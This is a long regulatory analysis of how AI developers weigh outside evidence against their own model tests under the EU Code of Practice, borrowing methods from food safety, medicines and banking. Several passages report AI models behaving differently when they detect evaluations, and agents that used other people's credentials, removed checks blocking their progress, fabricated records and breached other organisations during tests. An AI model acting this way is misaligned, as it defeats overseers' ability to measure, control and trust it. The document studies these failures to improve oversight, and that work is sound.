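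The prior is also open to dispute. With the better evaluation, a prior of 10% would fall to 1.2% and a prior of 60% to 14%, so the company should report results for several priors. The calculation above also treats uplift as either present or absent, but an evaluation that reliably detects a large effect may miss a moderate one.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayesian updating is easier to follow with odds, the probability of uplift divided by the probability of no uplift. A prior of 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the model provides uplift, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model doesn't.

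Suppose a report describes how attackers used a similar model against a hospital, and the company decides that this triples the odds, from 3:7 (30%) to 9:7 (56%). A second report about the same attack then appears. If the company triples the odds again, it gets 27:7 (79%). The second report should barely change the odds unless it contains new facts.

The error can also persist after a good evaluation. A clean result from a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity reduces a probability of 56% to 12.5%, but reduces 79% only to 30%, the company's prior. The company might then wrongly conclude that the incident and the evaluation had cancelled out.

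Reassuring evidence is just as easy to count twice. If two evaluations each have 50% sensitivity because testers used the same weak tools, two clean results leave the probability at about 19%. A company that treated the results as independent would calculate 12%.

Duplicate evidence can be hard to spot. If the panel members knew about the hospital attack when they gave their estimates, the 30% prior already reflects it. A company should therefore record what each estimate relies on. Banks have a related problem when they combine their own loss records with those of other banks.

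### Weight of evidence

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) often has to combine laboratory experiments, population studies and expert judgement that do not fit into one formula. Its *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) describes how assessors assemble the evidence into lines of similar type, weigh each line and then integrate them.

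They consider three properties. Reliability is how correct the information is. Relevance is how much it would help to answer the question if it were fully reliable. Consistency is how compatible the different pieces are. For the hospital scenario, a summary might look like this:

| Line of evidence | Reliability | Relevance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's test: no success in 20 simulated attacks | High for the tools and computing budget used | High, because it concerns this model | No uplift found |
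| A security firm's report that criminals completed an attack with a rival's model | Medium, because the firm sells protection | Medium, because the models are similar | Suggests uplift |
| An expert panel's estimate | Medium, because few experts took part | Medium, because they judged this type of model in general | 30% chance of uplift |

Hardy and colleagues also distinguish standalone lines of evidence, which can each answer the question alone, from complementary lines, which can answer it only together. Some evidence that appears to conflict is complementary. For example, a hacking test helps estimate p₁, the chance that an attack succeeds with the model, and crime statistics help estimate N, the number of attempts. If the model scores badly on the test but attacks are common, the two findings don't conflict, because the company needs both figures to calculate the expected harm.

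When standalone lines of evidence disagree, assessors should check whether differences in reliability and relevance explain the disagreement, rather than simply dismiss one line as unreliable. If those differences don't explain it, assessors may have missed a weakness in the evidence, or the question may be too vague and need splitting into narrower ones.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 show why it can help to split a question into parts. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that in an exercise on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. No report from the exercises scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Both results can be correct, because the model may save people a lot of time without making their plans workable.

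Assessors need to understand each type of evidence, and the method leaves much to their judgement. Two competent teams could fill in the table the same way and still reach different conclusions, because EFSA has no rule for how many "medium" lines of evidence outweigh a "high" one. Hardy and colleagues suggest leaving out each line in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. They also recommend expressing the conclusion as probabilities where possible. If assessors can't do this at all, each probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and they should ask whether the evidence supports any conclusion.

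AI companies face the same difficulty when they rely on overall judgement. Anthropic's February 2026 policy shifted emphasis from pass-or-fail capability thresholds to overall risk assessments, according to *Section 2* of an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Zvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not reached its next biological threshold, but complains that nobody knows what result would have triggered it.

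### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers use them for nuclear plants and railways. The argument starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the hospital scenario, the main claim could be that releasing the model will not materially help criminals attack hospitals. It might depend on four smaller claims:

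- The model cannot complete the attack in the company's tests.
- The testers got as much out of the model as a criminal group could.
- The model did not hide its abilities.
- No new tools are likely to change this before the next assessment.

This structure shows which claim each piece of external evidence affects. Records of how criminals use similar models bear on whether the testers did as well as criminals could, and forecasts bear on what new tools may change. If a report of a successful attack shows that the criminals used better tools than the testers, it undermines the claim about the testers without having to outweigh the company's test. The main claim then fails until the company repairs it.

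A safety case also shows how doubt accumulates. If the four claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 81% (0.95⁴).

A safety case is prone to bias because its author starts from the desired conclusion. A company that wants to release a model will look for evidence that supports each claim, and a long, orderly document can make a weak argument look strong. Someone outside the product team should therefore be assigned to challenge the argument. Safety cases also have no set rule for how much evidence a claim needs.

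The justification that Measure 7.2 requires in the Model Report is close to a safety case, although the Code does not use that term. A company could write the justification as a safety case, assess the evidence for each claim with EFSA's method, and calculate probabilities where it has defensible numbers.

### How evaluations can mislead

Newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts from evaluations and real use and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Depending on the model, a random evaluation transcript was rated as more test-like than a random one from real use 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of commercial models, the newest one did best.

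The experiment measured whether models can recognise tests, not whether they behave differently in them. Anthropic has looked for effects on behaviour by examining models' internal activity during audits. For Mythos 5.2, it found that treating the situation as a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives almost no indication of whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

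OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that tests can make models look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models behaved in a safety evaluation of whether they respected warnings and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluation, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

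The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the task. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were being evaluated, the results did not change significantly, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one changed them substantially, in opposite directions. The test matched real situations only approximately, and OpenAI was studying its own models, so other companies should not use this result to dismiss their own failed tests.

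*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends reporting the different ways in which models interpret a test, because these affect behaviour differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. A company therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed number of points from a model's test scores.

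The company also can't assume that last year's correction still applies. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. This also matters for market analyses, because a rival's reassuring test result may have the same flaw as the company's own.

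Under-elicitation has a more predictable effect, since it makes a model look less capable. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a company's measurement of offensive cyber capabilities is a lower bound, because others may elicit stronger capabilities from the model. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers, but it may be hard to tell whether they have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one provider listed methods such as fine-tuning and tool use, but did not show that these methods matched what attackers would do.

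A test's format can also hide a danger. In November 2026, Anthropic published a paper arguing that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real conversations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might refuse a request at first but help after the user gradually changes the context.

Saturated tests also can't measure the full extent of a model's abilities. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. On a harder test, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the unofficial *Overview* of Mythos Preview's system card.

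### When external evidence should outweigh a reassuring test

The Bayesian example suggests a rough way to weigh external evidence against a test result. Assuming 90% specificity, a clean result divides the odds of uplift by 9 if the evaluation's sensitivity is 90%, but only by 1.8 if it is 50%. An independent incident report that triples the odds therefore outweighs a clean result from the weaker evaluation but not from the stronger one. The report and the clean result cancel out at a sensitivity of 70%.

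External evidence should usually outweigh the model's own test results if it shows why the test had low sensitivity. An example is a report that criminals used a similar model with ten times the testers' computing budget. A professor's general warning that AI could be dangerous doesn't qualify, because it gives no reason to think this test missed anything.

External evidence should also prevail on questions the test did not address, such as whether a chatbot's influence grows over weeks. Vanschoren points out that a model that scores below the frontier on general benchmarks can still have dangerous propensities, and that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms.

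Incidents can also justify trusting a whole group of tests less. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. This small change shows that a company can raise its risk estimate without a failed test on the new model.

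### When the test should prevail

The main advantage of a direct test is that it examines the model the company wants to release, while external evidence usually concerns other models, other users or an earlier year. The company can also repeat the test, change one condition at a time and inspect each attempt.

Published research can also suffer from under-elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines this problem in five applied fields and argues that a claim about a model's abilities means little without a description of how the researchers elicited them. A study that used a weak model without tools could make a new model look safe. If the company's own thorough test shows that the model isn't safe, the company should rely on its own test.

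External evidence is also easier to cite selectively than test results. Suppose ten studies each double the odds of uplift and ten each halve them. Together they leave a prior of 30% unchanged, but a company that cited only six of the reassuring ones would lower its estimate to 0.7%. Measure 7.3 makes this harder to do with tests, because it requires the Model Report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks.

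The relevance of evidence can be hard to judge even when it is recent. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second autonomy threshold. Zvi disputes this, citing METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The estimate was for a newer internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close. A new measurement on Mythos 5.2 would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about how close the models are.

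### Rules for resolving a conflict

The company should first explain the discrepancy, as EFSA's method requires. But a motivated team can explain away almost anything, for example by saying that the criminals were unusually skilled, so the company should accept an explanation only if it leads to a prediction it can check. If it thinks skill made the difference, it should give its model to equally skilled testers and see whether they succeed.

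This often leads to a new test, which must differ from the old one in the suspected respect. In the Bayesian example, if a test with 90% sensitivity replaced the one with 50%, a clean result would lower the probability of uplift from 19% to 4.5% and a positive one would raise it to 79%, so the new test could settle the question. A different type of test may also help. Infobae reported that OpenAI has used auditing agents with a large computing budget to search for failures. The agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records.

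A company could misuse this rule by repeating tests until one finds no uplift. Even if the model provides uplift and each test has 90% sensitivity, the chance that at least one of five independent tests will miss it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The company should decide in advance how many tests to run and count all the results. New tests also take time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Some questions, such as how many criminals will try an attack, can't be answered by a laboratory test.

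If doubt remains, the company can widen the safety margin under Measure 4.1. That margin must account for under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments." Suppose the next risk tier begins when a model completes 20 of the 30 steps in a simulated attack, and the new model completes 14. If outsiders later got earlier models to complete up to five more steps than the company had, a margin of five would put the new model at 19, below the tier. If external evidence suggests that attackers now gain eight steps from better tools, the company should widen the margin to eight, which puts the model at 22, and treat the tier as reached.

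*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic increased the safety margin of its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, as its models' cyber capabilities rose. But a margin works only if the company can roughly estimate how wrong it might be. A margin doesn't protect against kinds of harm that nobody has measured, and a company that sets it after seeing the results can choose one that lets the model pass.

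The strictest rule is to presume the higher risk until there is better evidence. EFSA often does something similar with chemicals in food, and may base its conclusion on the single study that would protect consumers most. For AI, this rule is easiest to defend when the harm would be severe and irreversible and the company cannot finish a decisive test before release.

A general rule of presuming the higher risk whenever external evidence conflicts with the model's test results would let one poor study block any model. It could also discourage companies from looking for evidence of risk, a serious drawback when Measure 3.1 lets them decide how far to search. A sensible order is to look for a testable explanation of the conflict, run the test, and widen the safety margin to cover the uncertainty that remains. The company should presume the higher risk only if it cannot justify a margin, and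 it should state what evidence would change its mind.

### Whether worrying evidence should meet a lower bar

One argument for a lower bar is that wrongly releasing a model can cost far more than wrongly delaying it. If a delay costs €10 million and releasing a dangerous model would cause €200 million of damage, the delay is worthwhile whenever the model has more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. Companies also have a financial interest in reassuring results, and they produce many of those results themselves.

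Another argument is that a model that breaks into a realistic network has shown it can do so, but a model that fails may do better with other tools. Appendix 3.2 reflects this concern, since it calls for companies to minimise under-elicitation and does not mention the opposite error.

However, alarming evidence is often wrong. Security firms may profit from alarm, forecasters overestimated how much models would help novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and the models in OpenAI's study looked worse in tests than in use. False alarms also do harm, since a company that withholds a useful hacking model because of one may leave hospital security staff without a tool they need.

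The strongest objection to a lower bar for evidence of danger is that a company may add caution several times. It might exaggerate the evidence, add a safety margin, and then apply a very strict limit, so that nobody could tell how likely it thought the harm was.

A company can avoid this by applying the same standards to all evidence when it estimates the probability, and reflecting the unequal costs in its safety margin and acceptance limit. Successes and failures can still count differently under the same standards. If a test almost never produces a false alarm, a success will raise the odds far more than a failure lowers them. A lower bar makes sense for deciding what to investigate. One credible but unconfirmed report may justify another test, even if it doesn't justify stopping a release.

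### From a conflict to a decision

Suppose the company in the table above sets its next cyber tier at a 20% success rate in a complete simulated attack on a hospital. Its model failed in all 20 attempts, each limited to 10 million tokens. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 0 to 17%. On this evidence alone, the model is below the tier, and the company could release it without special cyber safeguards.

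Then a security firm reports that criminals used a rival's similar model to break into a hospital. Three news sites repeat the story, but the company counts it as one incident. The company starts from the 30% prior, this time for the chance that the model reaches the tier. It assumes that the small token budget cut the test's sensitivity to 50%, so the clean result lowers the probability to 19%. The incident triples the odds, which raises the probability to 42%. If the expert panel had already known about the attack, the probability would stay at 19%, which is still too high to ignore.

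The company looks for an explanation and finds that the criminals used 100 million tokens per attempt and special software for scanning networks. It predicts that its own model will also do better under these conditions. It runs 20 new attempts, and the model succeeds in two, a success rate of 10% with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 32%. Because the interval includes 20%, the company applies its safety margin and treats the tier as reached.

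Under its Framework, the company will release a model in this tier only if attackers facing its safeguards would succeed in no more than 10% of attempts. The company adds filters and hires outside specialists to get round them. The specialists succeed in one of 20 independent campaigns, or 5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 25%. Multiplying this by the 10% success rate gives an estimate of 0.5%. Multiplying the upper ends of the two intervals, 32% and 25%, gives 8%, which is still below the limit.

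The company therefore accepts the risk of a general release with filters. It offers an unfiltered version only to vetted security teams and assesses that version's risk separately. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Fable 5, which has additional safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which a small number of trusted partners can use with relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic had earlier withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its large increase in capabilities.

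The 0.5% estimate assumes that each group must find its own way around the filters. If someone publishes a reliable method, any group could use it, and the success rate would return to about 10% (upper end 32%). Under Measure 7.2, the company should list the publication of such a method as a condition that would invalidate its decision. If that happens, the company must update its Model Report, and it should suspend general access until it has repaired and retested the filters.

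## What providers have disclosed about their use of external evidence

A company that weighed its evidence this way would have a long record of how literature, incidents and expert views affected its decision. Most of that record stays with the company or goes to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders rely on published summaries, system cards and voluntary risk reports. Those from OpenAI and Anthropic include some cases where external evidence changed the company's work and others where the company mentions it without any visible effect.

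### The duty to publish summaries

Under Measure 10.2 of the European Commission's chapter, a Signatory must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the mitigations at a high level. The Signatory may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would make its mitigations less effective.

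The measure doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so the company makes the first judgement. It could argue that the AI Office already has the full report, so publishing a summary would add nothing to the assessment. But other companies need these summaries for their market analyses, and independent researchers need them to check for mistakes. The case for publication is strongest for the most capable models, because their results are the best guide to what other models will soon be able to do.

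Even a full summary does not have to list the company's literature searches or the experts it consulted, so the company may have used methods that do not appear in its public documents.

### OpenAI's public framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code. It also serves as the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires. The table compares it with the eight methods in Measure 3.1.

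| Method | What OpenAI states | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches | Does not name them, but uses "external research and data" | No sources or search methods |
| Literature reviews | Names them | No topics, databases or dates |
| Market analyses | Names them, along with "insights from other deployed models" | No models named |
| Reviews of training data | Does not mention them | None |
| Incident data | Investigates serious incidents "if applicable", and may consider incidents elsewhere in the industry when it reviews the framework | No databases or cases named |
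| Forecasts | Does not mention them | None |
| Expert interviews or panels | Consults internal and external experts | Gives several purposes, but no numbers, questions or selection rules |
| Consultation of lay people | Does not name it, but may seek input from "other stakeholders" | No groups or methods named |

Much of this wording follows the Code. It confirms that OpenAI recognises the duty, but reveals little about how thoroughly the company searches.

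The absence of forecasts is surprising because the full Framework must contain timeline estimates for the next risk tier. OpenAI may have given these estimates only to the AI Office. Suppose a reader was 90% sure that OpenAI makes such forecasts, and thought a company that makes them had a 60% chance of mentioning them in a public summary. Their absence would lower the reader's confidence only to 78%.

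OpenAI's framework covers the four risks that the Code specifies. OpenAI says it identifies risks through a "holistic" process that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. It doesn't state which other risks it considered, such as risks to public mental health, or why it left them out. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI searched broadly and found no other systemic risks or searched only for evidence on these four.

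OpenAI writes that it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to harmful manipulation. It currently estimates probability and severity only for the other three risks, although Measure 3.4 requires an estimate for every systemic risk. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better way to address manipulation than testing a model beforehand. If so, external evidence is especially important before release. Records of past influence operations and interviews with people they targeted could support at least a rough estimate, but OpenAI does not describe any such sources.

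The framework gives more detail on nuclear weapons. OpenAI explains that building one takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, so it focuses its safeguards on biological and chemical threats. It prioritises biological tests because the potential harm is greater. Testing a model can't show how hard fissile material is to obtain, so information from outside the model clearly influenced OpenAI's priorities, but OpenAI cites no sources for that information.

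One of OpenAI's thresholds also depends on external evidence. A model reaches the second tier for chemical and biological threats if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that new releases do not raise. To apply this threshold, OpenAI needs evidence of what novices could do with the 2021 tools, which testing the new model alone cannot provide. The internet-only group in the trial by Hong and colleagues could provide some of this evidence, although its participants used the internet as it was in 2025.

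*Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI's account of its practices from 31 July, mentions the company's network of outside testers, its work with government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom, and expert input, but gives no example of external evidence changing a risk judgement. OpenAI also reports working with European cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure since May to give them access to its cyber models. These partners may know how often criminals attack hospitals and which defences fail. OpenAI describes the programme as help for defenders and does not say whether it uses the partners' knowledge in its risk assessments.

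### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has separate documents for legal compliance and for its voluntary policy. Its Frontier Compliance Framework serves California's law and "other regulatory requirements", according to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*. When Anthropic announced this framework, it listed cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control, but not harmful manipulation. The announcement was about California's law, so Anthropic may still assess manipulation under the Code.

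Anthropic's voluntary policy provides more evidence of how the company reasons. The version in force since 8 July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires periodic Risk Reports and has sections on their contents, redactions and external review. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the reports come out every three to six months and should cover threat models, evidence and reviews of past decisions. They should also state a model's total risk candidly, even if its marginal risk is small. A company could publish much less than this and still comply with Measure 10.2.

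The first report, from February 2026, covers only a small number of catastrophic risks that Anthropic considers particularly salient, so it is of limited use for learning how the company searches for less familiar ones. The 186-page August report reveals that Anthropic has an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Competitors can use this disclosure as external evidence in their own forecasts.

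Anthropic also uses earlier evidence as a kind of Bayesian prior. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 bases its case on several claims, the first of which is called "Prior expectations". This claim rests on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty researchers have had in producing models that are misaligned in a coherent or subtle way. The second claim introduces the results of Anthropic's own alignment tests.

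Of these three arguments, the difficulty of producing misaligned models best fits the Code's definition of model-independent information, because it could inform the assessment of many models. Experience with earlier models is closer to information about similar models under Measure 2.1. Both could become less reliable as models become more capable, so Anthropic would need to recheck them for each new generation.

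### How an incident at one company affected another

The clearest case of external evidence changing a company's work followed the agent incidents of July 2026. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own evaluations and discovered that its models had breached other organisations. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. The timing strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review.

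Casar was more critical and saw nothing in Anthropic's reply to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught the breaches. The case shows both the value of external evidence and the danger of relying on it, because Anthropic might have found the breaches much later if OpenAI had disclosed nothing.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the incidents also contributed to Anthropic's higher rating for misalignment risk, which was already in the August Risk Report. A news summary on the investment platform Webull adds that Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose "low" to be more cautious. The summary doesn't separate the influence of OpenAI's incident from that of Anthropic's own. Without numbers, it is also unclear how much the estimated probability changed.

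Anthropic's own tests led it to withhold a Mythos model from general release and to start a joint project to secure critical software, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Misuse reports are another source that several companies can use. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, ranging from cyber operations and fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic writes that it used what it learned in each case to strengthen its safeguards. For Anthropic, this is mostly post-market monitoring, because people had misused its own models, but another company could use the same cases as external evidence for its scenarios. Nearly all of the cases involved models less capable than Anthropic's Mythos class, so they are a better guide to what attackers try to do than to what attackers could achieve with more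 capable models.

### Outside reviews

Outside experts can find errors in a company's reasoning that more tests would not reveal. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report that covers the risk of AI automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* finds no problem with how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but objects that the argument overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

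The updated review already accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, so METR did not think those changes would close the gap. The review covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR notes that it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. A company that cited the review in support of a newer model would go beyond what METR checked.

Anthropic says that since 29 April 2026 its policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust did not request one for the August report. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* recommends that it request one next time. At OpenAI, external experts "may" advise the Safety Advisory Group on a proposed release, but the public framework doesn't specify when the company must ask them.

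### Independent ratings of company frameworks

SaferAI has published the most detailed scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and an explanation for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

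They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment made by any of the 12 on every criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Even the best commitments combined reach only 28% in risk analysis and evaluation. The Code defines best practice by what the companies accept as best, so if their practices resemble their published commitments, a company could match its peers in this area and still fall far short of older industries.

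Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. The paper's structure links this criterion to open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for problems without a fixed list. A company that looks for new risks mainly in research papers and incident reports might therefore get little credit for it, though the criteria are based on a framework by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) that includes literature review in risk identification.

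Campos and most of his co-authors also worked at SaferAI, so the organisation helped write the standard it applied. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they measured whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and that companies may not do what their documents say. A company would get a low score if its thorough procedures were unpublished, and a high score for a good policy that it ignored.

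Two other comparisons set company documents beside the Code, but neither shows how well the companies search for evidence. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects excerpts from the documents of more than a dozen companies, but it uses the third draft of the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) list Measures 2.1 and 4.1, respectively, next to company frameworks. Of the five frameworks with dates, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta predate the obligations that took effect in August 2025. xAI's is dated 20 August and Google DeepMind's 22 September.

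All these comparisons date from 2025, before OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic published its first Risk Report. Anthropic's 34% rating therefore does not apply to its current policy.

### Reasons for withholding detail

Companies have some good reasons to leave out detail. A description of a filter's weaknesses could help an attacker, and OpenAI points out that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Anthropic removed an appendix from its February report. The table of contents does not give the appendix's subject, so readers cannot tell which conclusions depend on it.

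In its July account, OpenAI also argues that rules should be pragmatic and flexible enough to adapt as technology changes. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be sensible when the science is uncertain, but object that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. They warn that without a record of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise. OpenAI has since promised to publish a changelog explaining its reasons within 30 days of any material update.

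A common format would make disclosures easier to compare. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) warns against Model Reports without a common structure and proposes a template that covers the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods and the statistics. Because these items concern tests of the model, a template for external evidence would need others, such as the question investigated, the date of the last search, the main sources and what the company changed as a result. Christoph also notes that no system yet connects combined incident data to the baselines that companies use in evaluations.

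Companies have less reason to keep external evidence secret than test results, because much of that evidence is already public. A company that lists the papers it read on hospital ransomware gives away few trade secrets. But experts may have spoken in confidence, a threat report could show criminals which forums a company watches, and a well-organised review of papers on dangerous viruses could itself help someone make one. In these cases, the company could still publish the type of source and how it affected the assessment. It could disclose, for example, that interviews with hospital staff led it to add a test on backup systems, without naming the hospitals or describing the weakness in those systems.

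## Comparable duties in medicines, environmental and banking law

Under Measure 3.1, companies decide how often to search for external evidence and what records to keep. EU law on medicines, construction projects and pesticides has more detailed rules for gathering evidence. Until the end of 2024, so did the rules for banks that modelled their own operational risk. All these duties are older than the Code, so their results show what tends to work and what goes wrong.

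### Weekly literature searches for medicines

Clinical trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, trials with 3,000 participants have a 74% chance of producing no cases, yet about 100 people would suffer it if a million took the medicine. Companies therefore have to keep collecting safety evidence after approval, which is known as pharmacovigilance.

Module VI of the EU's guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices covers reports of suspected side effects. In the module's first revision, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected companies to search widely used medical literature databases, such as Medline or Embase, at least once a week, and it kept this interval in the second revision, in force since 2017. Companies also need procedures for following local journals in the countries where they may sell the medicine.

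A published case is valid for reporting if it identifies a reporter, a patient, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The company must report a serious case within 15 days of becoming aware of the publication. If one of the four elements is missing, the company should try to find it and must keep the incomplete case for its own safety evaluation.

New rules also cover planned reviews of social media, such as a project analysing patients' forum posts about a medicine. According to the European Medicines Agency's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026), the company must document the project's objectives, its sources, the data and period it covers, the method of review, and how staff will handle any side effects they find. Authorities can ask to see this document. The full requirement has applied to new projects since 18 September 2026. An AI company that monitors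 criminal forums could use almost the same five headings.

Module VI is due for revision, with a public consultation scheduled for the last quarter of 2026 (Bahri, 2025, *Update on the EU-Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (EU-GVP)*).

### The Agency's own searches

Dozens of companies may sell the same substance, and each would have to find and report the same article. Since 2015, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has therefore searched part of the literature itself. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the EMA began with 50 common substances, such as ibuprofen, and estimated that 4,000 companies would benefit. The current list contains 309 groups of active substances and 100 groups of herbal ones, according to the EMA's *Medical literature monitoring*. In June 2020 the EMA added nine substances, including chloroquine and ivermectin, because researchers were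 investigating them as treatments for COVID-19.

Under the European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *Detailed guide regarding the monitoring of medical literature* (2015), a contractor searches one large database every weekday and two specialised ones every month, generally without restricting the language. Staff screen each result within a day and record why they accepted or rejected it. The EMA publishes the search strings and selection criteria, and the searches must be reproducible. According to an EMA user guide, the daily screening results appear in a restricted area of EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects. Outsiders can therefore check the method more easily than the individual decisions.

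Companies must still search any literature that the EMA's service does not cover, and the EMA can cover only as many substances as its budget allows. Citeline's *EMA's Medical Literature Monitoring Service Creates New Complexities For Pharma* reported that several companies initially struggled to fit the service into their procedures.

### Finding a signal in EudraVigilance

EudraVigilance pools reports from companies and national authorities, which in turn receive many of them from doctors and patients. Like AI incident databases, it lacks a reliable count of the people who used a product without harm. Analysts therefore often compare reports with other reports. One measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

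PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)].

Suppose the database holds these reports:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine X | a = 20 | b = 480 |
| All other medicines | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 |

Liver failure makes up 4% of the reports on medicine X and 1% of the reports on all others, so the PRR is 4, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 6.2. Medicine X would easily meet a common rule for flagging a combination for investigation, which requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a statistical test suggesting that chance is an unlikely explanation.

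The PRR does not mean that medicine X makes liver failure four times as likely. If a newspaper story led doctors to report twice as many cases of liver failure after medicine X, the PRR would rise to 7.7 even though the medicine had not changed. Reports about other medicines can also hide a real problem. If the comparison group included another medicine with 4,000 more reports of liver failure and 1,000 more of other reactions, the PRR for medicine X would fall to 0.84. Statisticians call this masking, and can correct for it by removing the other medicine from the comparison.

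Most side effects never reach such databases. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Under-reporting does not bias the PRR if doctors under-report all reactions to all medicines equally, but they are more likely to report a reaction that is new or dramatic.

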